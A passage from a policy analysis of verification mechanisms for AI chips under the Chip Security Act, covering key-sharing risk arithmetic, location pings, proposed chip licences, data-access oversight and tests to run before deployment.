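If three must agree, an attacker needs at least three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three holders and five ways to choose four, so the risk becomes:

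(10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2) + (5 × 0.01^4 × 0.99) + 0.01^5 ≈ 0.001 per cent

That is about one chance in 100,000. The table adds the risk of sabotage, assuming a 1 per cent yearly chance of each kind of attack on each holder.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that a saboteur destroys enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |
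| All five | 0.00000001% | 4.9% |

These figures also assume that thieves have to start again each year. If a patient intelligence service collected shares over a decade, each holder's chance of being compromised at some point would be about 9.6 per cent, and the chance of losing three shares would be about 0.75 per cent. If the holders replaced all the shares every year, so that old ones became useless, the ten-year risk would be about 0.01 per cent.

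The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Say all five holders keep their shares in the same model of security device, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds a way into that model. The total risk is then:

0.5 per cent + (99.5 per cent × 0.001 per cent) ≈ 0.5 per cent

This is about 500 times the earlier figure, and adding more holders with the same device would hardly change it. Holders under the same government create the same problem without any theft. If three of the five are American companies, one secret court order could compel three valid signatures.

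The holders should therefore come from different countries and use different suppliers, so that no three of them share a government or a product. In a treaty between two rivals, each side might hold two shares and a third country might hold one. Neither rival could then act alone, but either could act with the third country's help. To prevent that, the parties might also require at least one signature from each side. The holders would also need to check each update themselves, as the SolarWinds case showed.

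### The four approaches compared

These safeguards matter most where the verifier's access reaches furthest into the chip.

| | FlexHEG | Location pings | Zero-knowledge proofs | Outside monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of access | A processor on the chip's data path, possibly able to block work | Signed replies from the chip | A network tap, or signed reports from a network card | Taps on cables, and a sealed room that handles the developer's data |
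| Who holds the keys | Each device has a signing key; several parties could share control of updates | Each chip has an identity key; the manufacturer signs the firmware | The developer and the tap share a hashing key; no key controls the AI chips | Each side holds the keys to its own computers |
| What a theft would allow | False reports, stolen models, and stopped chips if the device can block work | False locations with a chip's key; possibly control of the chip with the firmware key | Forged traffic records, or cheating where the verifier won't look | Reading stored traffic, if thieves also got the archive |
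| How the owner could cheat | Open the enclosure and extract the key | Copy the chip's key to a device in the declared country | Train on undeclared chips, or exploit a flaw in the proof software | Send traffic around the taps, or use an undeclared site |
| Readiness | Needs research; nobody has built the full design | In use with cooperative customers; unproven against tampering | No proof yet of a frontier training run; proof of concept forecast for mid-2029 | Some parts exist; nobody has built the full system |

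FlexHEG's safeguards have to be the strongest because a single device can read and sign so much data. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Petrie's alternative spreads the licence check over thousands of small blocks, so an attacker has to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure protects them all. Ansari suggests using existing performance counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and enclosed processors where the verifier needs more assurance. That would at least keep the deepest access out of data centres whose owners have given no reason for it.

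### Whether the limits would last

Technical safeguards constrain attackers and manufacturers, but a legislature can order manufacturers to remove them. Bill Foster's planned licence bill would widen the access in this way. News reports differ on what an unlicensed chip could still do. Newsroom America and Infobae report that a chip would need the licence to connect, while Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that it would need the licence to run at all.

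That difference matters because a chip that couldn't join a cluster might still do useful work alone, while one that couldn't start would be useless. All three accounts come from one interview with MIT Technology Review, and Foster has not published a text.

The idea of preventing unlicensed chips from starting up is older than the Chip Security Act. In May 2025, Reuters reported that it was part of Foster's original plan. Congress's bill left it out, and Foster now intends to restore it. At least one of the act's supporters has therefore seen location checks as part of a larger plan from the beginning.

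The act's wording is a weaker barrier to this than it looks. The kill-switch clause in Huizenga's text limits only what the act directs Commerce to require, so Commerce could still choose to require more. Commerce must also later assess ways to prevent the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and could then make "enhanced" mechanisms compulsory. A licence is an obvious way to prevent unauthorised use. Still, the more natural reading is that Congress didn't want kill switches under this act, and a court might well agree. But the clause could not stop a later Congress from passing Foster's bill.

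Mandates have also become narrower. The bill introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on every covered chip, whereas Huizenga's version lets Commerce accept audits instead. Rehman, who wants stricter enforcement, points out that Commerce was once required to impose the enhanced mechanisms it found appropriate and now "may" do so. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said officials were discussing physical changes to chips for location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). By June 2026 the bill specified that it did not direct Commerce to require physical changes for that purpose.

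NVIDIA's practice has moved the other way. Fleet Intelligence went from an optional service to a condition for some foreign cloud providers in about a year, without any new law. This doesn't mean that every check will grow into a kill switch, but it is reason enough for a buyer to ask what the chip's existing firmware would allow if the rules changed.

### The case for licences and the case against

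Foster's bill would address a weakness of pings, which Ynet points out reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't disconnect the chip. If smugglers move a chip with a four-year working life to China, the United States can prosecute any seller it finds, but the buyer keeps the computing power. If the chip needed a new licence every 30 days and Commerce refused to renew it once the chip went missing, the buyer would get at most 30 days of use, or about 2 per cent of the chip's life, and few people would pay $45,000 for that.

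A licence would therefore directly reduce the smuggler's profits and work even against buyers whom American courts can't reach. It would also make location checks more useful, since a missing reply would have a consequence. For a supporter of export controls, this is a much stronger argument than the hope that smugglers will find evasion too expensive.

But enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. If location checks wrongly failed 0.1 per cent of 100,000 chips, investigators would have to look into 100 chips. With automatic licensing, those 100 chips could stop working for honest customers. If licences depended on location, an attacker could also shut down a chip by delaying its replies. Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring a human decision and allowing an appeal before a licence lapsed, but a smuggled chip could keep working in the meantime.

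Foreign customers might also refuse to depend on permission from Washington. A former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles warns of this in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). He writes that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the name of the rules. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

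The satellite case applies better to licences than to location pings, because a change in US policy could disable a chip that depends on a licence but not one that only reports its location. The article nevertheless uses the case against two other bills as well as the Chip Security Act, whose lightest option is an audit. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence about verification, because export bans and Chinese government pressure would have increased its sales anyway.

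NVIDIA said in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in the Taipei Times). A licence that Congress required by law would not be secret, so the remaining objection is that keys could be stolen or destroyed. The safeguards above reduce that danger without removing it. Timing is also a problem. If Congress required licences in 2027, before secure off-switches were ready, manufacturers would probably have to start with firmware checks. A capable smuggler might remove these, leaving honest customers with all the risk.

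### Who may see the records, and who checks the verifier

An agency that can't control a chip can still misuse information about it. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, but it doesn't specify what officials may use the register for or when they must delete old entries.

The act applies two parts of the 2018 export-control law. One keeps companies' information from the public but lets Congress and its audit office, GAO, see it. The other exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on administrative procedure, including the ordinary route to review in court. A foreign data-centre operator that thought Commerce had misused its records would therefore have few ways to complain. The act's reports to Congress would end about five years after it became law, but the power to keep the register has no end date.

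Commerce would have few people to watch the system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the House committee's version would require ten more full-time employees and cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention examining verification software or checking how anyone uses the data. Commerce would probably rely heavily on NVIDIA.

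CBS News reports that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence will support the Commerce Department's audits. But NVIDIA has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or what happens to a customer who fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Responding to worries about such systems, the CAIS Action Fund says that location checks only extend what manufacturers already have, through a software update that introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities. That may be right about hardware, but new software can have flaws, and giving the government existing data is a new use of that data.

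The easiest protection is to collect less. An export official needs to know which chip replied and whether it could be in a forbidden country. Data on power use, workload and software versions helps the operator run the data centre, so it could stay there. The verifier could also delete the detailed timings after a few months and keep only the result, unless the chip is under investigation.

The system should log every search of the remaining data, including who searched, which chip they looked up and why. A separate body should hold a copy of the log that the agency can't change, since the Athens case showed that intruders can tamper with logging on a machine they have compromised. In the United States, GAO or Commerce's inspector general could review the entries. A rival state would have no reason to trust either, so a treaty would need auditors from both sides.

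People can also add new purposes with good intentions. Rehman wants the chip register to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an AI treaty. It probably could, which would give countries negotiating a treaty a head start. But customers who had accepted the register as a check on smuggling would see it used for a different policy. Congress could avoid that by naming treaty verification as a purpose now, or by requiring a new vote before anyone used the records for it.

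### What to test before deployment

A buyer can learn a lot about how narrow the access is before installing thousands of chips. The most direct test is to assume that the verifier's credentials have already been stolen. The buyer gives all of them to a team of attackers, has the team attack a small test cluster, and records everything they read, change or stop. If they can only collect signed replies, the reporting channel is as narrow as its designers claim. The buyer should then repeat the test with a test version of the firmware signing key, which will almost certainly give the attackers much more access.

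Several cheaper tests cover particular safeguards:

- Compile the published firmware independently and compare its hash with the chip's report.
- Offer the chip a validly signed update that is missing from the public log, then one without the owner's signature. It should refuse both.
- Record everything the chip sends during a check, and account for every field.
- Cut off the verifier's servers for longer than any stated deadline, and see whether the chip keeps working at full speed.
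- Declare a test key stolen, and time how long it takes every chip and verifier to stop accepting it.

A regulator also has to test whether a chip's owner could fool the location checks. It could place chips at locations unknown to the people running the checks, and pay a second team to make a chip abroad look as if it had never left the country. The team should have control of the network and spare chips to take apart, as a real smuggler would.

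None of these tests can prove that a chip has no hidden function. A malicious circuit might stay inactive until a particular date, or until it receives a secret number that no tester would guess, and the chip would behave normally until then. Buyers who fear this need access to the design and some way to compare it with the finished silicon, which no AI chip manufacturer currently offers in full.

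Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act would require some of this work, but possibly not until a year after the first mechanisms became compulsory. Commerce would have to study whether enhanced mechanisms could add vulnerabilities, how easily owners could tamper with them, and what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Its initial report to Congress has to cover feasibility and cost but not those questions. Commerce could include them anyway, and would then have the answers before it chose which mechanisms to require.
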